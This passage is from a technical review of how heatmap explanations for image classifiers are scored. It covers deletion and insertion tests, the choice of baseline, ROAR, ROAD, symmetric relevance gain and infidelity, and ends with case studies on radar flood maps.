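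In their second proposition, Picard and colleagues state that the gradient map and SmoothGrad are optimal when removal adds uniform noise between 0 and 1 to a pixel. The sign is wrong, because this noise brightens pixels by 0.5 on average, and brightening a pixel with a positive weight raises the output. In the two-pixel model, adding noise to pixel 1 first gives average outputs of 1.2, 2.7 and 3.2, while starting with pixel 2 gives 1.2, 1.7 and 3.2. Starting with pixel 2 therefore gives the lower deletion score, but the gradient map ranks pixel 1 first. The proposition does hold if the noise darkens pixels on average, as in the second row of the table. If the noise averages zero, every order gets the same average score.

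Their experiments use yet another operation, replacing the pixel with noise instead of adding noise to it. The average drop is then $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$, which is −1.2 for pixel 1 and 0.4 for pixel 2. Neither the gradient nor gradient times input ranks pixels by this quantity in general.

The error affects which method scores best under added noise, but not the conclusion that the best method depends on the baseline. Wang and Wang reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a poor deletion score for a gradient map may only mean that the test and the map measure different things, because a gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

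### Deletion and insertion rankings on ImageNet

In a deep network the drops no longer add up, so experiments are needed to tell whether the baseline matters in practice. Picard and colleagues made heatmaps with more than 15 methods, each on its default settings, for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. They computed deletion scores on over 2,000 photographs and repeated the comparison with different baselines. The full set of 11 baselines included five kinds of single colour, two kinds of noise, two ways of shuffling pixels and two ways of scrambling an image's wave patterns.

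The deletion ranking changed greatly with the baseline, so someone who wanted to promote a particular heatmap method could probably find an ordinary-looking baseline that favoured it.

Brunke and colleagues saw the same effect in single photographs. For a photograph of a flamingo, the RISE map scored better than the Grad-CAM map on deletion when they replaced the pixels with a blurred copy, but worse when they replaced them with zeros. With the blurred copy, RISE also scored worse than Grad-CAM when they removed the least relevant pixels first, so the order of removal can change which map scores better even when the baseline stays the same.

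Across 14,000 heatmaps of the ResNet50, Picard and colleagues found that changing the baseline affected the insertion ranking far less than the deletion ranking. They argue that this stability comes from a flaw in the insertion test, so it isn't a good reason to prefer insertion. The test starts from an image made entirely of the baseline, which is unlike anything in the training data. A heatmap scores well if adding its first few regions quickly makes the image more like the training data, and this may favour the same heatmaps whatever the baseline.

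Their main evidence is that about 80% of the insertion score comes from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score comes from images close to the training data. The 80% appears to be a cut-off they chose for the plot, where they marked the steps over which each score builds up 80% of its area and looked at how unusual the images were at those steps. It shows roughly where the score comes from, but doesn't precisely measure how much of it is unreliable.

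The shapes of the curves explain part of the contrast between the scores. Suppose deleting the top 20% of pixels lowers the output steadily from 1 to 0, and inserting the same pixels raises it from 0 to 1 just as quickly. The deletion score is 0.1, all of it from images with at least 80% of their pixels intact. The insertion score is 0.9, of which 0.4 comes from images with less than half of their pixels restored. Much of any high insertion score comes from heavily altered images.

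Deletion rankings depend on the differences between heatmaps' scores, and those differences can come mainly from unfamiliar images with many pixels missing. If the output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, a heatmap that needs 20% of the pixels deleted to reach 0 has a deletion score of 0.1, and one that needs 60% has a score of 0.3. Two thirds of the gap between them comes from images with more than 20% of their pixels missing. Picard and colleagues suggest that deletion could be reliable with a baseline that removes information precisely enough, but the share of a score that comes from familiar images is weak support for this.

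They repeated the comparison on a vision transformer with 6,000 heatmaps and nine baselines. Deletion was as unreliable as before. Insertion depended on the baseline more than it had for the ResNet50. They attribute this to the transformer's design and to how its training images had been altered. Insertion's stability in the earlier comparison may therefore be partly due to the ResNet50.

### A baseline that empties the last layer

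If the ranking depends on the baseline, a researcher needs a way to choose one. Picard and colleagues want a baseline that removes a region's information and keeps the altered image close to the training data, but none of the common fills did both well. The two goals conflict because a fill that ignores the rest of the photograph breaks up its structure, and the more thoroughly it replaces the content, the less the image resembles the training data.

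An inpainting network avoids the strangeness, but it can restore a deleted cue, such as the husky's snow. Picard and colleagues show that it can also stop a deletion score from distinguishing a structured heatmap from a random one. They had a diffusion model fill in the pixels marked by one heatmap of each kind for the same photograph. The model reconstructed the same content both times, so the two heatmaps would get nearly identical scores.

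They therefore add three conditions. The network should give almost equal scores to every class when shown an image made only of the baseline, which does not happen with several common baselines. The baseline should not depend on the photograph, or it will keep some of the photograph's information. It should depend on the network, because an image that looks empty to a person can still contain evidence that the network uses.

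Their own baseline is the low-response pattern they make with MACO. It might work because the network's scores are $z = Wh + c$, where $h$ is the list of features entering the last layer, $W$ contains that layer's weights and $c$ its constants. If $h = 0$, the scores equal $c$, and nothing in the image affects them. The distance from $h = 0$ to a training image is the size of that image's feature list, so the distance to the nearest training image can't exceed the size of the smallest list.

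This helps explain why the pattern gave a better compromise than the simple fills. The pattern also meets the three extra conditions by design, at least when the optimiser gets close to zero and the constants in $c$ are similar.

But the comparison favours this baseline. Picard and colleagues measure the removal of information by how far the network's scores shrink, and they construct the baseline to remove everything from those scores except the constants, so it is likely to do well. The argument about distance also sets a limit without showing that the limit is small. For example, if the smallest feature list among the training images has size 20 and most neighbouring training images are 5 apart, an image with no features is still an outlier. The argument covers only an image made entirely of the baseline, while a deletion score comes mostly from mixtures of baseline and photograph.

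More importantly, a better compromise between the two requirements doesn't show that the resulting ranking of heatmaps is right. Testing this would need networks whose important pixels are known in advance. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that the optimiser may not find the best pattern, and that better inpainting baselines may become possible. For now, their pattern is a reasonable addition to a set of baselines, but there is little evidence for using it alone.

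### Scattered pixels lower the output faster

The shape of the removed area also affects the scores. Wang and Wang deleted pixels from ImageNet photographs and recorded the output of VGG-16. At first, removing random pixels lowered the output faster than removing those Grad-CAM ranked highest. Taken literally, this result means that a random heatmap is better than Grad-CAM.

Wang and Wang suspected that isolated pixels were the reason. The heatmaps that did best in their comparison, including the gradient map and guided backpropagation, have high values scattered like random noise, while those that did worse mark connected areas. To separate the effect of scatter from that of location, they took the 15,000 to 30,000 pixels that Grad-CAM ranked highest, out of about 50,000, and removed pixels from that set at random. This lowered the output faster than removing pixels in Grad-CAM's order or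 at random from the whole image.

Where the pixels are and how scattered they are therefore both contribute to the fall. The effect of the scatter is a fault in the test. A missing pixel's neighbours usually reveal its colour, so scattered removal leaves most of the content in place, and the network is probably responding to the speckle.

The comparison is fairer if we average every heatmap over the same regions and remove whole regions, as Samek and colleagues did with their squares. But the regions can be too big to distinguish the methods. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes a test that replaces a single box around each heatmap's centre of mass. All the methods did about equally well, and only slightly better than random noise, probably because the object is usually in the middle of the photograph.

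### Scoring a heatmap with the baseline that produced it

In the linear model, the ideal heatmap for a deletion score ranks pixels by how much the output drops when the score's baseline replaces each one. Sliding a one-pixel window filled with that baseline across the image measures exactly this drop. Scoring the resulting heatmap with the same baseline is circular, because the test repeats the measurement that produced the map.

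*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) recommends comparing each heatmap for a deep network with two reference pixel orders, one random and one found by a brute-force search for the best possible score. The second order is a kind of explanation, closely related to an occlusion heatmap. Heatmaps made by covering pixels therefore have an advantage on a test that uses the same operation.

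The experiments mostly agree that a heatmap scores better when the test changes pixels in the same way as the method that made it. In two earlier examples, integrated gradients with a blurred baseline did particularly well when the test blurred pixels, and Huber and colleagues' black-square maps for Pac-Man beat random maps when the test replaced pixels with black but not when it replaced them with noise.

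The original RISE results have the same weakness, because both RISE and the deletion test set pixels to zero. The scores below are for ResNet50.

| Heatmap method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE's lead on insertion is better evidence than its lead on deletion, because the insertion test used a blurred copy that RISE had not used. The sliding window also covers pixels, yet it came last on both scores, so covering pixels isn't enough for a good result. The flamingo photograph is another counterexample, because RISE lost with the zero baseline, the one it had used to make that map. In a deep network, a matching baseline is an advantage on average at best.

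Recent methods are deliberately circular, in that they optimise heatmaps for the scores used to judge them. Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, in *BEE*, note that the field has no agreed baseline or score, and search over baselines for the heatmap that suits a given score. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a second network to draw heatmaps, using the deletion and insertion scores as the training objective. Ranking pixels involves sorting, which has no useful gradient, so the method replaces the sort with a smooth approximation. It also ranks blocks of pixels of varying size instead of single pixels, to keep the second network from exploiting fine patterns that merely confuse the classifier, a safeguard that learned masks also need.

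The results for the vision transformer ViT-B/16 are averages over black, mean-colour and blurred baselines. The refined version takes three extra training steps on each test photograph, with the same objective. TIS is an earlier method that removes sets of tokens. The last column gives the average fall in the output, as a percentage, when each photograph is multiplied by its heatmap. The training objective did not include this measure.

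| Heatmap method | Deletion | Insertion | Average drop (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.286 | 0.498 | 84.3 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 11.2 |
| Schinagl and colleagues | 0.138 | 0.611 | 15.9 |
| Schinagl and colleagues, refined | 0.122 | 0.649 | 12.5 |

The refined version does best on the two scores it trained on and loses narrowly to TIS on the third. On a second transformer, ViT-B/32, it did best on every measure except insertion, where TIS led by 0.609 to 0.608. The gains seem to carry over to some extent, but the deletion and insertion scores mainly show that the optimisation worked. Schinagl and colleagues themselves describe these two scores as proxies that are sensitive to the choice of baseline.

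Using the same baseline for a heatmap and its score can be right. An engineer who wants to know which part of a camera image would cause the most trouble if it went black should use black for both. But it's a mistake to report the result as faithfulness in general. When comparing methods, the most informative scores are those from a baseline that none of the methods used.

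## Making the scores depend less on the baseline

Researchers have tried several ways to keep the choice of baseline from determining which heatmap scores best. Some combine the deletion and insertion scores, some retrain the network on the damaged images, and some use a fill that the network is less likely to detect. Others test whether a heatmap's values predict changes in the output.

### Rating the fill without a heatmap

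Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, begin by measuring how a network copes with a fill when no heatmap is involved. They remove regions in random order and average the output for the class the network originally predicted:

$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=0}^{n} f_c(x_{\pi,s})\Big]$$

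Here $n$ is the number of regions and $x_{\pi,s}$ is the photograph without the first $s$ regions in the random order $\pi$. The name stands for "reference out-of-model-scope". A high score means the network still recognises the photograph when much of it is missing. A low score suggests the fill itself confuses the network.

Infill from a diffusion model scored highest, while patches from other photographs made the output fall steeply. The choice of fill affected R-OMS most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of regions, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the regions' shape. A ResNet50 trained with a newer recipe confidently recognised photographs covered in flat patches, but the standard ResNet50 did not, so a person can't judge a fill by how natural it looks.

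A fill that changed nothing would get the best R-OMS score, and infill that restored the snow around a husky would also score well. R-OMS can detect a fill that confuses the network, but it can't show that the fill removed anything.

### Symmetric relevance gain

R-OMS also limits how much a heatmap can improve on a random order. If it is 0.2, the best possible deletion score, 0, is only 0.2 better than random, while an insertion score can be up to 0.8 better. A fill that quickly destroys the output therefore leaves deletion little room to separate good heatmaps from bad ones. Blücher and colleagues add the two gains, and R-OMS cancels:

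$$\text{SRG} = (\text{R-OMS} - \text{deletion}) + (\text{insertion} - \text{R-OMS}) = \text{insertion} - \text{deletion}$$

Both scores must use the same fill. This is the symmetric relevance gain, which is 0 on average for a random heatmap and at most 1. (In one printed formula, Blücher and colleagues swap the labels for which direction is better. The later formulas are right.)

They tested it on 100 photographs with 40 removal strategies, which combined five fills, four numbers of regions and two versions of ResNet50. They ranked six heatmap methods and a random order. Across the 40 strategies, deletion gave 17 different rankings and insertion gave 23. The symmetric gain gave only 7, which differed mainly in how they ordered the lower-ranked methods.

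Their results also show how much a heatmap gains from being scored with the same fill used to make it. Heatmaps made by covering regions and computing Shapley values scored 0.47 with a matching fill and 0.40 with the worst mismatch. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the best of the methods that don't cover anything, scored 0.35, so the Shapley heatmaps led even without a matching fill.

Picard and colleagues then tried the symmetric gain on 12 methods and 10 baselines, and the ranking still changed with the baseline. They suggest that the earlier result differed because that test lacked baselines that remove a lot of information. That is probably not the whole explanation, because the earlier test included patches from other photographs. The number of methods may also matter, since many more close pairs can swap among twelve methods than among seven.

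A more basic limit appears in the two-pixel model from the previous section, with output $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ and input image (0.1, 0.9).

| What "removing" a pixel does | SRG if the heatmap ranks pixel 1 first | SRG if it ranks pixel 2 first |
|---|---|---|
| Sets it to 0 | 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.30 | 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 |
| Lowers it by 0.5 | 0.45 − (−0.05) = 0.50 | −0.05 − 0.45 = −0.50 |

The winner reverses, as it did for deletion alone. The symmetric gain corrects for how fast the output falls under any order of removal, but not for a baseline that changes which pixel has the larger effect. I see no reason to expect any combination of the two scores to correct for that.

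### ROAR: retraining on the damaged images

Hooker and colleagues take a different approach, which is to make the damaged images familiar to the network. Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), works as follows:

1. Make a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train a new network of the same design from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
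4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced, training five networks each time.

If a heatmap ranks features well, removing the highest-ranked ones first should make accuracy fall quickly. Hooker and colleagues used an artificial dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative, to show why retraining the model after removing features helps. They removed the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, as it would for a good order. With retraining, it didn't fall until they started removing the informative features.

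On three collections of photographs, gradient maps, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation were no better than random at choosing which pixels to remove. SmoothGrad didn't help, but a variant that squares each noisy gradient before averaging did far better than random.

The main objection is that the retrained network is not the one the heatmap describes. Suppose a network recognises huskies only by the snow, although the dogs are just as informative. A faithful heatmap marks the snow. Once the snow is removed from every training image, the new network learns to recognise the dog, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful heatmap scores badly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend looking for a sudden drop at higher levels of removal. That works if the heatmap eventually marks the dog too, but a faithful heatmap need not, because the original network doesn't use the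 dog.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, construct the reverse case, in which the label depends on a single pixel. A map that always marks that pixel gets the best possible score, even though it contains no information about any network.

### The shape of the gap can reveal the class

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the shape of the removed region. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, split the information that an altered image $x'$ carries about the class $C$ into three parts, where $M$ is the mask:

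$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

$I$ is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The terms on the right are the information in the visible pixels once the mask is known, the information in the mask, and the part of the mask's information that can't be recovered from the altered image.

Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right, and a perfect heatmap marks the object. Greying out the object leaves only background, so the first term is 0. The mask's position gives the answer, so the second term is 1 bit. The grey patch is visible, so the last term, which is subtracted, is 0. The total is therefore 1 bit, and the retrained network can get every image right. ROAR would give the perfect heatmap the worst score. If the fill were undetectable, the last term would be 1 bit, the total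 0 and the accuracy 50%.

The leak is large in practice. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

### ROAD: a fill that is harder to detect

Rong and colleagues' solution, ROAD (remove and debias), replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, giving each of the four direct neighbours a weight of 1/6 and each of the four diagonal ones 1/12. If the direct neighbours are all 0.8 and the diagonal ones 0.2, the new value is 4 × 0.8/6 + 4 × 0.2/12 = 0.6. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't detect the replaced pixels because they are exact averages.

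They ranked eight heatmap methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how well the rankings from different tests agreed. The table gives rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | ROAD's fill |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
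| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Since retraining hardly changes the ranking with this fill, ROAD leaves it out. Testing one method took 33 seconds instead of 3,903.

Agreement between tests doesn't show that the shared ranking is right. The eight methods were also all versions of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation. Neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 have a correlation of 0.89, so filling in an isolated pixel with the average of its neighbours largely restores it. A heatmap with scattered high values may therefore score badly because the fill undoes the removal.

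### Smooth heatmaps have an advantage

Song and colleagues tested whether blurring a heatmap improves its score. They used three collections of photographs, nine kinds of heatmap and three levels of removal, which gives 81 comparisons. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of them and the ROAD score in 78. The blur uses only the heatmap, so it can't add information about the network.

It could still improve the ranking of the pixels by averaging out random speckle, so comparing two kinds of random removal is more convincing, because neither kind depends on the network. Song and colleagues removed either scattered pixels or a single rectangle from photographs of birds, then retrained the network.

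| Share of the image removed | Accuracy, scattered pixels | Accuracy, one rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Wang and Wang found the opposite without retraining. The results probably differ because a retrained network learns to ignore the speckle. In both cases, random pixels are a poor control for a heatmap that marks solid areas. A fairer control is the heatmap of a different photograph, which has a similar texture but marks the wrong places.

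### Keeping the top pixels instead of removing them

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, attribute many of the poor ROAR scores to negative values. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest values first, so pixels with large negative values, which can be informative, stay in the image.

For example, suppose "Pomeranian", "tennis ball" and "cat" all have a score of 2, and visible fur adds 1 to "Pomeranian" and 2 to "cat". The fur is evidence for a Pomeranian, but it lowers the probability of "Pomeranian" from 0.33 to 0.24, so a heatmap of the probability gives the fur a negative value. ROAR then removes fur from the cat photographs, where it ranks high, and leaves it in the Pomeranian photographs, so fur becomes a perfect sign of a Pomeranian in the altered data.

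This may partly explain why squaring helped in Hooker and colleagues' experiments, because squaring discards the sign. But squaring without averaging made the basic methods only slightly better than random, so discarding the sign can't explain the whole improvement.

Cai and colleagues reverse the test. They keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and retrain, so higher accuracy is better. The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels.

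| Images and test | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, top pixels removed (lower is better) | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| Digits, top pixels kept (higher is better) | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10, top pixels removed | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, top pixels kept | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
| STL10 photographs, top pixels removed | 60.2% | 62.2% | 65.9% | 60.7% |
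| STL10 photographs, top pixels kept | 60.2% | 60.4% | 62.7% | 72.0% |

All three methods do worse than random removal in ROAR, but better when the top pixels are kept. One variant retrains only the network's last layer, with a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through it, which makes it about 100 times faster. This also partly addresses the objection to ROAR, because the rest of the network stays unchanged.

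Cai and colleagues find the new results more credible partly because integrated gradients ranks first, as they expected from theory. This is weak support, since a test of heatmaps shouldn't depend on already knowing which method is best. The test also fills removed pixels with the baseline that integrated gradients uses, which may favour that method. The mask's shape can still reveal the class when the top pixels are kept, but this leak now raises a heatmap's score. On the digits, accuracy is at least 97% whether the top or the bottom tenth of the integrated gradients map is kept, which suggests that both sets of pixels trace the digit.

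A companion test removes the pixels with the largest values, positive or negative, and retrains the last layer. A larger drop in accuracy is better. With 90% of pixels removed on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 19.7% for integrated gradients and 19.1% for random removal, so integrated gradients did slightly worse than random.

In the new tests, integrated gradients did hardly better than random on Swin-T, a transformer trained on ImageNet, which Cai and colleagues had not expected. One possible cause is cancellation. For example, with $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$ and the image (1, 1), the output is 0 along the whole path from black, so both pixels score 0, although blacking out either alone raises the output to 1. Adding noise along the path improved the results, which fits this explanation.

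### Infidelity

The tests so far mostly use a heatmap's ranking and ignore the size of its values. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a score that uses the values themselves. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the change in output that a heatmap $\phi$ predicts and the change that occurs:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I \sim \mu}\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

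$I$ is the amount subtracted from each pixel, and a lower score is better. The researcher still has to choose $\mu$, the distribution of perturbations, and that choice can determine which map scores best. In the earlier example, with $f = x_1 x_2$ and the image (1, 1), the gradient map is (1, 1), while integrated gradients from black gives (0.5, 0.5).

| Perturbation | Infidelity of (1, 1) | Infidelity of (0.5, 0.5) | Best possible map |
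|---|---|---|---|
| Black out one pixel, chosen at random | 0 | 0.25 | (1, 1) |
| Black out both pixels | 1 | 0 | Any map that adds up to 1 |
| Any of these three changes, equally often | 0.33 | 0.17 | (0.67, 0.67) |

Yeh and colleagues prove this more generally. When the perturbations are vanishingly small changes to one pixel at a time, the best map is the gradient. When they set single pixels to zero, multiplying each value in the best map by its pixel's brightness gives the one-pixel occlusion map. When they set random subsets of pixels to zero, with a particular weighting of the subsets, the same multiplication gives Shapley values. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing random squares, because removing scattered pixels takes away little information.

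Infidelity therefore moves the choice of baseline into $\mu$, where it is at least explicit. It also has to be computed from the raw attribution values, because stretching a heatmap to fill the colour range can make its infidelity much worse without changing its deletion score.

### Why scores can disagree without being wrong

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that much of this disagreement arises because a heatmap doesn't state what it claims. They rewrite eight faithfulness scores in a common form, which separates the altered inputs, the response that counts as favourable and the way of averaging. The scores fall into three groups:

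- **Correspondence:** the values should predict or track changes in the output, as infidelity requires.
- **Dependence:** disturbing the marked features should change the output, as in a deletion test.
- **Retained support:** the marked features should be enough to support the output, as in an insertion test.

Two of these can conflict, as in an invented photograph of two goldfish in a bowl. The output is 0.9 for the whole image. One heatmap marks the left fish and another marks the bowl.

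| Region marked | Output without it | Output with only it visible |
|---|---|---|
| Left fish | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Bowl | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The bowl scores higher on dependence, because the second fish makes up for the loss of the first, while the fish scores higher on retained support. Both results are correct, and better measurement wouldn't reconcile them. The symmetric gain averages over such conflicts, which makes its rankings steadier but leaves it unclear whether a high-scoring heatmap is evidence of dependence or of retained support.

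According to Shanklin and colleagues, two scores can disagree because they measure different things or because one measures its target badly. They leave open which explanation applies when the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The answer seems to depend on the purpose. An engineer whose camera image may go black wants to know how the network reacts to black, so that reaction belongs in the score. If black is a stand-in for unknown content, the network's reaction to the black patch is an error. Shanklin and colleagues' scheme doesn't cover ROAR, because ROAR changes the network.

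### Which score answers which question

| Question | Score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Does this fill confuse the network? | R-OMS | The fill doesn't restore what it replaced |
| What happens if these regions fail in a known way? | Deletion, with a fill that imitates the failure | The heatmap concerns the same output |
| Are these regions enough for the prediction? | Insertion | An image made only of the fill gets a low output |
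| Which method ranks regions best overall? | Symmetric relevance gain | The winner stays the same with several fills |
| Do these regions hold information about the label that other regions lack? | ROAR, ranking pixels by absolute value | The mask's shape doesn't reveal the class |
| Can the original network's features still use these regions alone? | Keeping the top pixels and retraining the last layer | Heatmaps from other photographs do worse |
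| How do many methods compare when retraining costs too much? | ROAD | The heatmaps are about equally smooth |
| Do the values predict how much the output changes? | Infidelity | The perturbations match the intended use |

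## Two complete cases: radar flood maps and breast MRI

Two studies from 2026 show these choices throughout an investigation. In July, Schlegel and Hänsch tested perturbation heatmaps on a network that detects floods in radar images. In September, Poolpol and colleagues tested gradient and attention heatmaps on a network that classifies breast MRI scans, and used perturbations only to score the heatmaps. In both studies, the method of removing pixels during scoring affected the conclusions about the heatmaps.

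### A flood detector and its heatmaps

Radar satellites can observe floods through cloud and heavy rain. Open water looks dark in radar images because it returns little of the signal, but other surfaces can look dark too. The German Aerospace Center lists radar shadows, roads, airport runways and deserts as possible false alarms in a disclaimer for its flood service (DLR, 2022). Someone who relies on a flood map would therefore want to know whether the network uses the water itself or its surroundings.

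Schlegel and Hänsch trained a U-Net, a network that labels every pixel, to separate water from background. They used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods, with 60% for training and 20% each for validation and testing.

Because the network outputs a probability for every pixel, the researcher has to decide which pixels the heatmap should explain. Schlegel and Hänsch chose the area $A$ that the network labels as water. The relevance of a region $R_i$ is the average fall in the water probability over the part of $A$ outside the region:

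$$r_i = \frac{1}{N_i}\sum_{u \in A \setminus R_i}\big(p(u) - p_i(u)\big)$$

Here $p(u)$ and $p_i(u)$ are the water probabilities at pixel $u$ before and after the replacement, and $N_i$ is the number of pixels in the sum. The sum excludes the replaced region because the output changes most there, and including it would bias the score.

This exclusion can reverse the ranking of two patches. Suppose the network labels 100 pixels as water. Replacing a patch over 20 of them lowers the probability of water by 0.8 inside the patch and by 0.02 in the other 80 pixels. Replacing a patch of land lowers it by 0.03 in all 100 pixels.

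| Patch replaced | Average fall over all predicted water | Average fall outside the patch |
|---|---|---|
| On water | 0.176 | 0.02 |
| On land | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The exclusion also limits the score to measuring how a region affects the water around it. A network that labelled each pixel by its own brightness would get zero relevance everywhere, even though it relied entirely on the water pixels. If a large window covers all the water in an image, $N_i$ is zero and the score is undefined.

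### How region size changes the scores

Schlegel and Hänsch tried windows 8, 32 and 128 pixels wide, both without overlap and overlapping by half, and SLIC superpixels of similar sizes. The last column of the table gives the limits of the colour scales for one image when the perturbed regions were filled with the image's average. These values come from their earlier study, *On Perturbation-Based XAI for Flood Detection from SAR Images*.

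| Window width | Runs without overlap | Runs with half overlap | Colour scale in the earlier study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 pixels | 16 | 49 | ±0.01 |
| 32 pixels | 256 | 961 | ±0.003 |
| 8 pixels | 4,096 | 16,129 | ±0.0004 |

Smaller windows get lower scores because they change less of the image. But the covered area shrinks 256-fold from the largest window to the smallest, while the colour scale shrinks only 25-fold, so the smallest window has roughly ten times as much effect per pixel as the largest. Raw scores from different window sizes therefore aren't comparable, and a low score for a small region doesn't mean its pixels matter less.

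Large windows also blur the map. A 128-pixel square often covers both a river and its banks, and its single score can't separate their effects. The same stretch of river gets a different score when a superpixel follows its outline. Schlegel and Hänsch found that maps made with small windows or superpixels followed the image best, and that superpixels preserved its structures particularly well. They judged this by eye, and their deletion test compared only replacements, so the study doesn't show that finer maps are more faithful.

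### Five replacements, one network

For the comparison of replacements, they used overlapping windows of 32 pixels and averaged several runs wherever the replacement was random.

| Replacement | Typical heatmap |
|---|---|
| Channel minimum: the darkest value in each radar channel | Positive almost everywhere, and higher on land than on water |
| Class mean: the average of the background pixels | Water supports the prediction in some scenes and counts against it in others |
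| Local random constant: one value drawn to match the surrounding pixels | Like the class mean, with more local variation |
| Patch from another image | Like the class mean, with more contrast between water and land |
| Shuffled pixels | High along shorelines, low inside large areas of water or land |

The class mean, the local constant and the borrowed patch give similar maps because most pixels show land. Another earlier study, Schlegel and Hänsch's *Survey of Perturbation Approaches for Explainable ML*, lists the averages for one of the two radar channels, in normalised units, as 1.44 for land, −1.64 for water and 0.84 overall. These averages imply that about a fifth of the pixels are water, so a random patch or a locally drawn value usually looks like land too. All three methods therefore mostly test what happens when land replaces a region, so the agreement between their maps is weak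 evidence that the maps are right.

Schlegel and Hänsch sorted the scenes into five groups to find out when water supports the prediction under class-mean replacement. Water counted against the prediction in scenes with large, compact lakes (group I). In scenes with wide rivers (group II), water supported the prediction and land counted against it. They suggest that a uniform patch can help the prediction when it covers bright, rough spots in a lake, but can hurt it when it covers the clean, dark water of a river. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by replacing only the rough spots.

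The groups also partly reflect the heatmaps they are meant to explain. Schlegel and Hänsch identified them on a plot that places scenes close together if they are similar in seven properties, four of which were averages and spreads of relevance from class-mean heatmaps. Some difference in sign between the groups is therefore built in, and the amount of water in a new image may not predict the sign well.

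### The darkest value looks like water

Low values in a radar image are the main sign of water, so the channel minimum does not represent "no signal". The minimum was −6.27 in the same normalised units, far below the average for water. A patch of this value on land adds what looks like an unusually dark pond.

The heatmaps show land as important in every group of scenes. Within a single image, the scores on land are nearly constant, whatever the patch covers. Schlegel and Hänsch conclude that the patch acts as an outlier and that its contrast with the surroundings largely determines the score. A reader who didn't know what the patch was filled with might conclude that the network uses dry land to detect floods.

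Covering water with the minimum has a smaller effect, and in the *Survey* it barely changed the prediction. This doesn't show that water is unimportant, because the patch replaces one sign of water with a stronger one. Integrated gradients has the same problem with pixels that exactly match the baseline, but here the fill only has to belong to the same class as the pixel.

### Noise that registers as water

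The scoring stage failed in a similar way. Schlegel and Hänsch first ran the deletion test by adding Gaussian noise to the highest-ranked regions. The network then labelled those regions as water, whatever they had shown before, and no longer detected the real water reliably. A heatmap that correctly ranked the water first could get a poor score, because the network still labelled those regions as water after the noise was added.

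Their remedy is to swap the classes. They replace water pixels with the average of the background in the same image, and background pixels with the average of the water. Each deleted region then gives the network evidence for the wrong class. This makes sense when there are only two classes and no neutral value between them, but it relies on several assumptions:

- **The labels are right.** Someone has to decide which pixels are water before replacing them, and a mistake adds evidence in the wrong direction.
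- **An average looks like its class.** Real water and land both vary, while the replacement is uniform.
- **Swapping stands in for removing.** The test measures what happens if a region becomes the other class, which can differ from what happens if its content is unknown.
- **There is an obvious opposite.** With three classes, the researcher would have to choose which of the other two to insert.

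They discarded images with a lot of cloud and ran the test on the remaining 44. They measured the Dice score, which is twice the overlap between predicted and hand-labelled water divided by the sum of the two areas. A lower area under the curve is better.

| Scenes, by amount of water | Class mean | Channel minimum: share removed before the main fall | Shuffled pixels: area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
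| I, very high | Area of 0.6 to 0.7 | About 60% | About 0.7 |
| II, high | Dice falls to 0.3 within the first 30% removed | About 70% | About 0.7 |
| III, moderate | Area of 0.6 to 0.7 | 85% to 95% | About 0.3 |
| IV, low | Area of 0.6 to 0.7 | 85% to 95% | About 0.3 |
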